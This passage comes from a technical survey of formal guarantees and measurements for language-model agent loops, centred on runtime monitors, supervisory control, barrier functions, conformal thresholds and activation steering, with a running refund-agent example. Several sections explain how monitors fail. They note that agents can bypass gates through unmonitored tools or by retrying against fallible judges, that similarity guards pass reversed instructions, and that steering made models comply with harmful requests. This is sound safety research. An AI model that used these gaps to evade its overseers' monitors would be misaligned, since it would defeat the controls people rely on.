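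Itkin's experiments support only part of this account. In one, agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions, and outside code calculated each correction and instructed them to follow it. At b = 0.5, theory predicts stability with current information and instability with information five rounds old. The group's estimates swung clearly to both sides of the true value in 58% to 100% of runs with old information, depending on the model, and in at most 4% with current information. Language models can therefore transmit a delayed correction, but because the experiment imposed the correction rule, it couldn't show that ordinary fact-checking follows that rule.

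The other main experiment used ordinary fact-checking on 400 questions, again with information that was either current or five rounds old, and took 226,800 model calls. It didn't settle whether delay made the answers vary more or less, because the agents often declined to answer and the direction of the result depends on how one counts those cases. Itkin's revision also corrected the recorded delays in the earlier experiments and withdrew one interpretation of their data. The threshold is an exact result about an equation, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary fact-checking among language models obeys that equation.

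There is some direct evidence that such results don't automatically carry over to language-model agents. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), these agents tried to agree while some of them might behave adversarially. They sometimes failed in settings where classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, and changing the temperature or allowing more rounds didn't solve the problem. The theory guarantees agreement only if the agents follow the algorithm, and a prompt can't ensure that they do.

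## Theorems about fixed monitors that block unsafe actions

Ordinary software can block a model's tool calls, whereas a prompt can't ensure that the model follows an algorithm. Engineers can therefore prove guarantees about a small program that sits between the model and its tools, without proving anything about the model itself. The budget code is such a program, and its proof holds even if an attacker has taken over the model.

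A runtime monitor can block unsafe actions because an agent's reasoning has external effects only through its tool calls, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) notes. The monitor intercepts each call before it runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the monitor works out what state the call would lead to, then either lets the call run and records the new state, or blocks the call, keeps the old state and tells the agent why. Such a monitor doesn't have to judge in advance whether a script will make a forbidden payment, because it can block the payment when the script attempts it. But there are rules that no monitor of this kind can enforce.

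### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a system step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The proof follows from the information available to such a monitor. The monitor observes a single run, so the rule has to apply to each run separately. Confidentiality doesn't meet this condition, because whether a report reveals a secret depends on what the report would have contained if the secret had been different. The monitor also has no information about future steps. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have fixed the violation, because that step may never come. Finally, the monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is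 a safety property.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor to the second state, in which it halts any attempt to send. Another example is the rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver. A monitor can enforce this rule, but it can't make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops doing anything never breaks the rule.

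In a reflexive control loop, the monitor usually returns a refusal and lets the agent try something else. Schneider found that this variant doesn't make any more rules enforceable.

Monitors that block actions can't enforce some safety properties either, such as the three-day deadline for answering customers, because halting the agent doesn't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) develops this exception into a general test. It separates events that the monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A rule is enforceable only if every violation occurs at an event that the monitor can prevent. The deadline fails this test because the passing of time violates it, but the shop can enforce "no refund within an hour of a failed identity check" because the violation would be a refund, which the monitor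 can block.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) identifies exactly which rules a halting monitor can enforce when it can prevent every event. The monitor must be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged. Without transparency, a monitor that blocks everything would count as enforcing any rule that permits doing nothing. With both requirements, a halting monitor can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property, the rule permits doing nothing, and a program can decide whether any given finite run complies.

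### Monitors that hold actions back

Suppose the shop requires an audit log entry for every refund, and the agent usually pays the refund before writing the entry. The run then breaks the rule from the payment until the agent writes the entry. A halting monitor would have to stop the agent at the payment, even though the agent was about to comply.

An edit automaton can do better because it can suppress actions and insert them later. *More Enforceable Security Policies* introduced such monitors, and Ligatti and colleagues extended the theory to systems that may run forever. The monitor holds the payment back but lets the agent continue as if it had gone through. When the agent writes the log entry, the monitor releases both, and if the agent never writes it, the monitor never sends the payment.

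Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every "renewal property" for which doing nothing is valid and a program can check whether any finite run is valid. In a renewal property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid. Renewal properties include every safety property and any rule that a run must consist of complete transactions, such as a payment with its log entry.

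"The agent eventually closes every complaint it opens" is not a renewal property. The agent could open complaints 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3 and so on. It eventually closes every complaint, but after the start at least one is always open. A monitor that held back all actions until every complaint was closed would never release any.

Holding an action back also requires that nobody needs its effects in the meantime. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether the email should have gone out. Similarly, it can't hold back a refund if the log entry has to include the bank's confirmation number.

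*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds this restriction into a theory of monitors for language-model agents. Before each irreversible tool call, a gate must allow the call, block it or substitute another. Suppose a rule permits at least one run. The gate can enforce it, without interfering with agents that comply, exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which finite sequences of actions still comply. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this test. The gate can't take back a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would obstruct an agent that was going to confirm it. Substitution doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules, so for irreversible actions edit automata lose their additional power and roughly Schneider's limit remains. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for packaged agent skills, is designed within the same limit.

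The shop can often avoid the problem by writing the log entry before making the payment. "No payment without an existing log entry" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it.

Ray also asks whether software can find mistakes in the rules themselves, such as a rule that can never block anything. If the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can always answer this, because two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. The question becomes decidable if counters only go up and each is compared only with fixed numbers, along with a few further restrictions. These restricted rules still cover a daily spending cap for each customer, a quota on calls, and "send nothing more after the user withdraws access". For a cap of c, the gate keeps one running total per customer and day, and allows a payment v only if

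total + v ≤ c

A shop that writes its rules in this form can check them before it relies on them.

### Events that a supervisor cannot prevent

In factories, engineers had to distinguish events they could prevent from events they couldn't. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham survey a theory they had started a few years earlier. It describes a plant by the sequences of events it can produce, such as "part accepted", "machine breakdown" and "machine repaired". A supervisor watches these events and disables some of them. It can keep a machine from starting, but it can't prevent uncontrollable events such as breakdowns. In the formal definition given in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026), the supervisor chooses a set of permitted next events after each sequence of events, and this set must include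 all the uncontrollable ones.

A language-model agent's tool calls are controllable, but tool results, customers' messages, managers' decisions and the model's own thoughts are not. A monitor can therefore enforce the rule "never pay from the reserve account", because breaking it requires a tool call, but not "never consider using the reserve account", because a thought alone breaks it.

Other cases are less obvious, and the theory provides a way to work them out. Let Y be a set of states without violations. A supervisor can keep the system in Y if

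for every state in Y, every uncontrollable event possible there leads to a state in Y.

To find the largest such set, start with all states that contain no violation. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads outside the set, and repeat until nothing changes. A supervisor can guarantee the rule if and only if the system's starting state is still in the set. That supervisor blocks exactly those tool calls that would take the system outside the set.

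*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies this to an agent that releases software. No release may go live during a freeze, and an incident can cause a freeze at any time. In one design, once the agent starts a rollout, the infrastructure completes it without further action by the agent. If an incident causes a freeze before the rollout completes, the release can go live during the freeze, and the supervisor can't prevent either the incident or the completion. The calculation therefore removes every state in which a rollout is under way, and the only safe supervisor is one that never lets a rollout start.

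This fault is in the design of the rollout, so a better supervisor can't fix it. Gu and Zhu split the rollout into two steps: the software first goes to a staging area, and a separate tool call then publishes it. The supervisor can refuse the second call during a freeze. Of the 32 states in this version, only the two that already contain a violation must be removed. A shop that makes irreversible bank transfers would have the same problem if a fraud alert could arrive between the request and the payment. It would need a final release step that the monitor can refuse.

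A supervisor that refuses everything is safe, so Gu and Zhu also require that the agent can always finish its run, even if only by abandoning the task or handing it to a person. In the one-step design, no supervisor meets both requirements if it cannot control test results and human reviews. A manager could approve a release that the supervisor could then never allow.

Gu and Zhu represent an approval as a token that an action uses up. For refunds that need a manager's approval, this gives

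unused approvals = approvals given − refunds paid ≥ 0

so the agent can never pay more of these refunds than managers have approved. A database field that merely says "approved" doesn't guarantee this, because the agent could rely on it twice. If the token also records the order it belongs to, the agent can't spend it on a different one.

A reflexive loop responds to a refusal by trying again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. A stricter monitor can therefore let the agent finish in fewer calls than a more permissive one. Suppose that half the time the agent opens the reserve account before it makes a refund, and that once there, it requests a forbidden payment nine times out of ten and otherwise finishes the task properly. A monitor that blocks only the forbidden payment needs 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 model calls per task on average. A monitor that also refuses to open the reserve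 account needs only two on average, because the agent has an even chance of choosing the direct route at each attempt. Gu and Zhu's calculation assumes that the model's odds stay the same after a refusal, which may not be true of real models, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Shields and trusted fallbacks

Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, and Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied them in 2018 to controllers that learn by trial and error. Engineers supply a finite model of the environment and a safety rule, and software calculates which actions in each state keep the rule satisfiable, whatever the environment does next. The shield hides the other actions from the controller or replaces them with safe ones.

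Ray counts the gate for language-model agents as a kind of shield, but points out two differences. Shields require software that can check exactly whether a state is safe, whereas some of an agent's rules must be checked by a judge that makes mistakes. Shields also require a finite or otherwise simplified model, while a tool call can contain any name, amount or text.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control software in the 1990s, uses two controllers. A complex controller that nobody has proven safe normally runs the system, and a simple, proven one serves as a backup. A switching program hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. For example, an experimental autopilot may fly an aircraft as long as the standard autopilot could bring it back to level flight. The safety proof covers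 only the simple controller and the switching program.

For the refund agent, the obvious fallback is to stop and call a person, but this isn't always safe. Suppose the agent has to cancel an order before it can refund it. If it stops between the two steps, the customer has neither the kettle nor the money. A better fallback is a short program that pays whatever the shop owes for cancelled orders. It works only if the money is still there, so the monitor should allow a cancellation only if

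budget ≥ refunds already owed + price of this order

The monitor must also refuse any other payment that would use the money set aside. With $80 in the budget, the agent could then cancel one order for $45 but not two. Whenever the agent fails, the fallback can complete every refund under way.

### Control barrier functions

For systems described by numbers, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a number h, computed from the system's state, that is zero or more as long as the system is safe. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles because it keeps falling, while a barrier function shows that a system stays safe because it never falls below zero. In discrete steps, the monitor requires

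h(next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now)

for some fixed α above 0 and at most 1. Each step then leaves at least the fraction 1 − α of h, so after k steps

h(k) ≥ (1 − α)ᵏ · h(0)

and h never becomes negative if it starts at or above zero.

Let h be the money left in the refund budget, and suppose $1,000 is left and α = 0.3. At least $700 must remain after the next step, so the agent may spend at most $300. If it always spends the maximum, the next two limits are $210 and $147. It will have spent $657 after three payments and have about $28 left after ten.

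With α = 1, the rule is the ordinary budget rule, which lets the agent spend everything at once but prevents overspending. A car needs a more gradual limit because it can't stop at the last moment if it approaches a wall at full speed. A budget has no momentum, so a smaller α only slows the spending. With α = 0.3, a malfunctioning agent needs at least seven payments to spend 90% of the budget, and somebody may notice before then.

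The monitor also blocks some correct refunds. When only $80 is left, the limit is $24, so the monitor would block the $45 refund that the customer with the cracked kettle should get.

A safety filter based on a barrier function often changes a proposed command just enough to satisfy the inequality. This makes sense for a car, because braking slightly harder than planned usually does little damage. But the filter would cut the kettle refund from $45 to $24 to fit the budget, and the customer would get the wrong amount. A refund monitor should therefore block the request and let the agent or a person decide what to do.

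The method also requires that, in every state, at least one action satisfies the inequality. In the budget example, paying nothing always satisfies it. But if the bank can deduct a $5 fee at any time and only $3 is left, the fee would make h negative, and the monitor couldn't prevent it. The monitor therefore has to keep enough money in reserve to cover such fees, just as Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor has to avoid states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a violation.

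### What the guarantee covers

All these theorems are about the sequence of actions, not the reasoning behind it, so a monitor with the ordinary budget rule still allows the $80 refund for a $45 kettle. Gu and Zhu say their guarantee covers which actions occur, in what order and how often. It doesn't cover a software patch with a hidden back door, or a release a person approved without noticing that it was malicious. The monitor also allows any call that the rules permit, even if an attacker's instruction led to it.

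Some rules can't be checked without understanding what a text means. One of Ray's examples is the rule that an assistant must never email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Code can check the list, but the gate needs a judge to recognise personal information. Ray's theorem about enforceable rules still applies if that judge is always right. If the judge can make mistakes, the gate has to trade missed violations against wrongly blocked actions. For a single decision, there is a best possible trade-off, and no combination of judges can improve on it if they all use the same information.

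Ray tried 23 models as judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them malicious, and set each judge's threshold by a method that guarantees, under certain conditions, an average miss rate no higher than a chosen target. At a target of 5%, the resulting thresholds made every judge block everything, because with only about 17 malicious examples for setting the threshold, the method can't guarantee a rate below about 1 in 18, even for a judge that catches all of them. At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. More examples would allow a less strict threshold, but the guarantee would still hold only for violations like those in the sample.

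An agent that keeps trying may also eventually get a violation past a fallible judge, whereas the budget code blocks the hundredth request for $90 just as it blocked the first. Ray also proves that tests run without the gate can't show how well the gate will work, because two agents can behave identically when nothing blocks them, but after a refusal one stops and the other tries a different violation.

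A formal rule may also fail to cover everything people want it to prevent. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognises every way to send a message, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Similarly, the refund agent might be able to give away money through gift cards, free replacements or cancelled invoices. If the budget code checks only the refund tool, the agent can overspend in these other ways even though the proof about the refund tool is still correct.

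A rule can also cover every relevant action and still fail to achieve its purpose. If the shop added a program that sends an automatic reply just before the three-day deadline, every customer would get an answer in time, but not the kind the shop had in mind. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from a formal rule, testing it on particular cases or building a prototype, and comparing the results with what people wanted. This can uncover mistakes, but it can't prove that none remain, because what people want is not written as a formula.

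### Whether the requirements hold

A proof about a monitor applies to a real system only if that system matches the proof's model. Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over under four assumptions: the monitor's record is correct at the start, it stays correct after each step, the list of forbidden states includes every unsafe state, and no important action or outside event bypasses the monitor. They describe how each can fail. The initial record might contain an approval that nobody gave. The software that interprets requests might mistake a request to delete the real database for one to delete a test copy. The list of forbidden states might omit a leaked password. The agent might call a service directly from a command line, or the monitor might not receive notice of a freeze.

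These assumptions are about ordinary software and procedures, so they can hold no matter how erratically the language model behaves. This is a major advantage over the stability theorems, which depend on facts about the model that nobody knows.

Engineers can make every payment go through the monitor by running the agent in a sandbox and keeping the payment service's password outside it. They also have to keep the agent from changing the monitor's code and records. This is harder for agents that can run any command on a computer, because one command can have many effects. *Tether* (2026) infers such an agent's actions from its requests to the operating system and checks them against rules verified in Lean, but its reported results cover only the actions it can model.

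Whether a safe fallback exists depends on the task. A shop can usually hand a case to a person, provided it has dealt with half-finished steps like the cancelled order. It's harder to find a fallback for an agent that controls a moving vehicle, because stopping may cause an accident.

The most fragile requirement is that the monitor has accurate information about the true state. It can keep an accurate record of the actions it allowed, but it relies on outside sources for everything else. If a fraud alert never reaches the monitor, a sandbox doesn't help. Gu and Zhu suggest that the monitor query the source directly before it allows the next action. The monitor also has to handle requests one at a time, so that nothing changes between the check and the payment.

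Part of the state needed to check the rule "refund only justified complaints" is in the customer's own words. The shop could add a database field for "item arrived damaged" and have the monitor refuse refunds when the field is empty. This rule would be easy to enforce, but if the model fills in the field after reading the complaint, the monitor is only enforcing the model's interpretation. A misreading would lead to an unjustified refund without violating the formal rule. It would be better if a warehouse worker filled in the field after inspecting the returned kettle, because the monitor would then have evidence that doesn't come from the model.

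## Measurements of how meaning varies and drifts in repeated loops

If a model fills in the field that the monitor checks, the shop needs the model to interpret the same complaint the same way each time. Researchers have measured how much a model's behaviour varies when somebody rewords a request, runs an agent again or feeds a model its own output. Many of these measurements depend on judging whether two texts mean the same thing, and the usual tool for this often mishandles the word "not".

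### Small edits that reverse an action

"Refund the customer" and "do not refund the customer" lead to opposite actions, though they differ by only two words. Embeddings are supposed to represent meaning, so they should separate such pairs. Software usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

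Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard that an agent system used to catch rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. The guard raised an alarm if the similarity between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 meaning-breaking edits in the test, none of which scored below 0.83. One edit, which scored 0.96, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites.

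A stability proof would need a constant K such that, for every pair of texts,

harm ≤ K · distance

Let the distance be 1 minus the cosine similarity. Suppose that an instruction to refund $45 and its negation are as close as the two drug instructions, about 0.04 apart. Confusing them costs $45, so K must be at least 45/0.04 = $1,125. A guard that allows distances up to 0.4 then limits the harm to $450 at best, which is more than the $80 left in the shop's refund budget.

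Embeddings do respond to negation, but differences in wording can hide the effect. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it in mostly new words. In Frias's examples, natural reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and faithful paraphrases about 6%, so the paraphrases' embeddings were further from the original. When reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the two best embedding models placed a reversal further away than a paraphrase 79% to 90% of the time. These tests used only ten pairs of each kind.

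A guard can't easily use this, because the amount of rewording to expect is unknown. Frias fitted a version that took word overlap into account on one set of texts and tested it on two others. It reached 75% accuracy on one of these and 53% on the other, which came from a separate writing session, where guessing would give 50% on either. Training on better examples may do more. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), for instance, retrains embedding models on sentences with negations and hedges. But a proof needs the inequality to hold for every pair of texts, including untested ones. A distance that bounded the harm would have to put "refund" and "don't refund" far apart in every possible wording, so it would have to include a reliable way to judge what each text commits the shop to.

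### Trajectories, attractors and regimes

Nicolas Tacheny's *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, from December 2025, uses embeddings to follow a text through a loop. Each round puts the current text a(t) into a fixed prompt and takes the model's answer as the next text:

a(t+1) = F(a(t))

The trajectory is the sequence of embeddings e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on. Tacheny rescales cosine similarity to match people's ratings of sentence pairs. On this scale, 95% of the pairs that people rate as very similar score above about 0.65.

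A cluster is a stretch of consecutive rounds in which each text has a similarity of at least λ to the one before it and all the texts stay within a distance ρ of the stretch's centre. A cluster can include a few outliers, but no more than κ in a row. Its centre, called the attractor, is the average of the cluster's embeddings, rescaled to length 1. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor draws nearby states towards it, but here the term only describes where the texts have been.

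The three regimes are defined in terms of clusters. A loop is contractive if it stays in one cluster from some round on, oscillatory if it alternates among a finite set of recurring clusters, and exploratory if it keeps moving without a stable attractor.

Tacheny ran two loops of 50 rounds with one small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, at temperature 0.8. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, Tacheny prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its exact meaning, and in the other, to summarise the text and then negate the main idea in an abstract way.

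| Measurement | Paraphrase loop | Negation loop |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | Settles near 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters with ρ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 5, 2 and 1 | None |

Tacheny classes the paraphrase loop as contractive and the negation loop as exploratory. The same model can behave very differently under different prompts, which is useful to know when designing a loop. But "contractive" means much less here than in Banach's theorem. The theorem is about two starting points moving closer together, and this experiment had only one. Under a contraction the steps would also shrink towards zero, but the model was still rewriting the sentence in round 50. At the finest resolution, the spread of the five clusters was 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080, so it didn't steadily decrease, although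 Tacheny says it did.

The meaning wasn't entirely stable either. By the last round, music was fostering connections "across cultures and time zones", and the mention of generations had disappeared, though the similarity of about 0.75 was still well above 0.65. A refund policy could lose one of its conditions in the same way.

The negation loop raises a bigger problem. Its texts alternate between two positions, which looks like oscillation, yet Tacheny reports no oscillatory loop. From round 33 to round 38, reality is by turns absolute, a human construct, objective, a human interpretation, objective and a human construct. Consecutive texts in a cluster have to be similar by definition, so a loop that flips every round may never form a cluster, and the method then calls it exploratory. A refund agent that switched between approving and denying a claim could be labeled exploratory if it reworded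 its decision heavily each time, or contractive if it only added and removed "not", since that might hardly change the embeddings.

Tacheny treats the model as a black box, describes the findings as observational, and makes no claims about what would happen after the observed rounds.

### Self-critique with and without an outside check

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, October 2025) measured loops closer to the ones in this report, in which models repeatedly review their own answers. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) worked on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. Half the sequences had no outside help, and the other half received one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, in the third round.

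In sequences without an outside check, the average change between versions, measured as edit distance relative to length, fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop was 84% for Claude but only 37% for Gemini. In sequences with an outside check, the average change rose 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four.

The measurements don't establish DeVilling's conclusion that self-critique without outside evidence has a structural limit and tends towards repetition. Except at the outside check, the models were told to improve their answers without adding new information, and that instruction would itself discourage large changes. Even so, many sequences kept changing, and only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unaided sequences levelled off by the study's own threshold. One would also expect the rebound after adding new material to a text, and a false "fact"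 might have produced it too.

DeVilling reports that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly over the unaided rounds. This is more relevant than edit distance, which can't show whether an answer improved.

The argument that a model can't improve without new evidence holds for some errors but not others. An agent can't find out by rereading whether a kettle really arrived cracked. But if it added two discounts that it should have applied one after the other, the question already contains everything it needs, and a second attempt might get the answer right.

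### Variation between runs and wordings

The 2026 studies mostly measure what agents do, which avoids some of the trouble with embeddings. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service tasks and on general research tasks. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is

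(2p − 1)²

This is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 for an even split. Four successes in five give 0.36.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists average consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Over five runs, a task that an agent passes in some runs and fails in others scores either 0.36 or 0.04, so an average of 0.87 means that 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed results. For the least consistent agent, the share was 47% to 70%. The most common rule violations in the customer-service tasks were wrong amounts in charges and refunds.

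Other tests found less variation. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of 733 model-task combinations gave the same result in all three runs at temperature zero. Eight tasks accounted for most of the variation, which suggests that instability is concentrated in particular tasks, although three runs will miss some variation that five would catch. Vague requests are one likely source of instability. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, the consistency of the agents' tool arguments was 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous ones.

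Rabanser and colleagues also gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Accuracy on the paraphrases was 0.76 to 0.96 times the accuracy on the original wording. This ratio can understate the problem because it compares averages. An agent that fails half the tasks in one wording and the other half in another would score 1. Most of the newest models handled rewording well in customer service, but some did much worse on the research tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer service leaves the agent only a few valid sequences of tool calls, so a misreading does less damage. Restricting an agent to a short list of actions narrows its options further.

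Zhang and Guo (2026) found in *AgentDiff* that wording affects agents more than layout does. They compared paraphrases and synonyms with changes to a question's order, formatting or irrelevant sentences. After they matched the two groups by the amount of text altered, rewording changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often. The gap fell to 11.1 points without the Qwen models. Small language models wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some paraphrases may have changed the question's meaning. Rewording usually left the agent's first action intact but altered its reasoning from the second step on, so a monitor that compared only the first step with a reference run would usually miss the change.

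Single cases can be far more extreme than the averages. *Read and Ignore* (2026) put agents in public-service scenarios without giving them a specific task. In the education scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was 0% with one rewording and 100% with another, though all three prompts were meant to have the same meaning. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that models' choices remained stable when another model reworded 262 prompts, but notes that other rewordings might still have an effect.

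Larger models aren't reliably more consistent. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) found that within a model family, the larger models were less stable when the wording changed. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were more stable under rewording, but that smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their approach varies more between runs.

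None of these figures can serve as the limit on disturbances that the stability theorems require, because they are averages over chosen tasks, and a change from 0% to 100% is the largest possible.

### Grouping answers by meaning

One response to all this variation is to ignore differences in wording and count only differences in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced a measure called semantic entropy in 2023, and in 2024 Farquhar and colleagues used it in *Nature* to detect answers that a model had made up. The method samples several answers to one question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

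H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Suppose the refund agent gives ten differently worded answers, five for $45 and five for $90. Grouping the answers by meaning gives 1 bit of uncertainty, because they are split evenly between two amounts. Counting each wording as a separate answer would overstate the uncertainty as 3.3 bits.

If all ten answers give a refund of $90, the entropy is zero even though the refund is wrong. The method detects answers that vary arbitrarily across samples, and Farquhar and colleagues did not intend it to catch errors that a model makes systematically.

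The formula is exact once the groups exist, but software has to form them by judging whether one text implies another, and there is no proof that it judges correctly. Frias tried replacing the embedding guard with a model trained to make such judgments. It ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time on one set of test texts, but only 53% on a separately written set. Grouping short answers is a different task, and the judgments may be easier there. For refunds, the shop could avoid these judgments by grouping answers by the amount in the tool call, though this would leave out the reasons for the refund.

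### Error rates from past cases

Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate without a theory of how the model works. Suppose the shop has 99 past refund drafts that people judged to be unjustified, and a program that gives every draft a doubt score. The agent may pay a new refund only if its doubt score is below the fifth-lowest of those 99 drafts' scores.

Now suppose a new draft is also unjustified. If the 100 drafts are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside). The draft passes only if its score is among the lowest five, so an unjustified draft has a 5% chance of passing. With n past cases, the lowest pass rate for unjustified drafts that the method can guarantee without refusing every draft is 1/(n + 1). This matches the limit of about 1 in 18 for Ray's judges, which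 had 17 malicious examples.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the score. It would hold even if the score were the number of letters in the draft, although the gate would then refuse most justified refunds too. So the guarantee depends on meaning only through the labels people gave the 99 drafts. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so the gate could do much worse on one kind of complaint, such as colours that don't match the photograph.

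A reflexive control loop easily breaks the assumption of exchangeability. When the gate rejects a draft, the agent writes another, and it may learn from the rejection what the gate blocks. The draft that finally passes has therefore been through a selection process, unlike the 99 first drafts used to set the threshold. Even if the agent learned nothing and each unjustified draft had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The shop could instead calibrate on complete loops, counting each complaint and all its revisions as one case. That would restore the guarantee as long as the customers, the model and the number of permitted attempts stayed the same.

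Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2021 that doesn't need exchangeability. It tightens the threshold after each error and loosens it after each success, and it provably keeps the long-run error rate close to the target even if the data change. But somebody has to find out afterwards whether each decision was right. The shop may never find out whether a refund was right, and a guarantee about the long-run error rate doesn't cover any particular payment.

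### Controlling the vectors inside the model

Inside a language model, each layer represents the text as vectors of numbers called activations. Control theory handles vectors well, so several researchers have tried to control the activations directly. Emily Cheng and Carmen Amo Alonso did this in 2024 with a linear probe, a weighted sum v·x of the activations x that estimates whether the text is becoming, say, toxic. If the sum exceeds a limit b, the method makes the smallest change that brings it back:

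x′ = x − ((v·x − b)/|v|²) · v

Multiplying out gives v·x′ = b, so the activations provably end up on the permitted side. The text could still be harmful if the probe is wrong about it. A probe for unjustified refunds would need labelled examples, and it could misclassify a new complaint just as the model could.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers as successive moments in time. They take pairs of prompts, one with the desired quality and one without it, and let ē(k) be the average difference between their activations at layer k. The controller adds a vector u(k) to the activations of the undesired prompts, and the average difference then follows

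ē(k+1) = A(k) · ē(k) − A(k) · u(k) + w(k)

where A(k) describes how strongly the layer responds to its input and w(k) collects everything this linear description leaves out.

Earlier steering methods make u(k) proportional to the current error. If every layer adds new error, some error always remains. PID control, a standard method in industry, adds two terms. One is proportional to the sum of all past errors, so it keeps growing until it offsets a constant disturbance. The other responds to the latest change in the error and reduces overshooting. Nguyen and colleagues give conditions under which the error stays bounded and the controller cancels the part of the disturbance that it can influence.

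The stated conditions don't quite suffice, because they limit the size of A but not its sign. Suppose the activations are single numbers and every layer reverses and halves the error, so A = −0.5. If the controller has no proportional term and gives the sum of past errors a weight of 0.5, it meets the stated condition for a controller without the third term (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 is below 1), but the error eventually grows by about 15% per layer. Real layers add their results to their input, so a complete reversal may be rare, but the proof would have to exclude it.

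Even a corrected theorem would describe only the average error across prompts. If one prompt has an error of +3 and another has −3, the average is zero even though both are off target. The theorem also wouldn't cover the step from activations to words, where a small difference in scores can decide whether the model writes "not".

In the experiments, the controller reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% for Llama3-8B, with small losses on a general knowledge test. The best of the simpler methods reached 0.7% for Gemma, and this 0.2-point gap is smaller than the spread between runs. Nguyen and colleagues also used the controller in the opposite direction, to make models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. This succeeded 76% to 95% of the time across the five models in their main comparison. The same mathematics covers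 both uses, because the theorem only describes how the activations approach a target that the operator chooses.

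## Probability models of repeated self-correction

A simpler kind of model records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Each round of self-correction makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. If a developer measures how often each change happens, and these rates stay constant, a short formula predicts the accuracy after any number of rounds.

### Two rates

Suppose the refund agent drafts decisions on 1,000 complaints and then reviews every draft once. Let A be the share of drafts that were right before the review. The error correction rate c is the share of wrong drafts that the review makes right, and the error introduction rate e is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. The accuracy afterwards is

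A′ = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)c

because the right answers are now the right drafts that survived plus the wrong drafts that the agent fixed.

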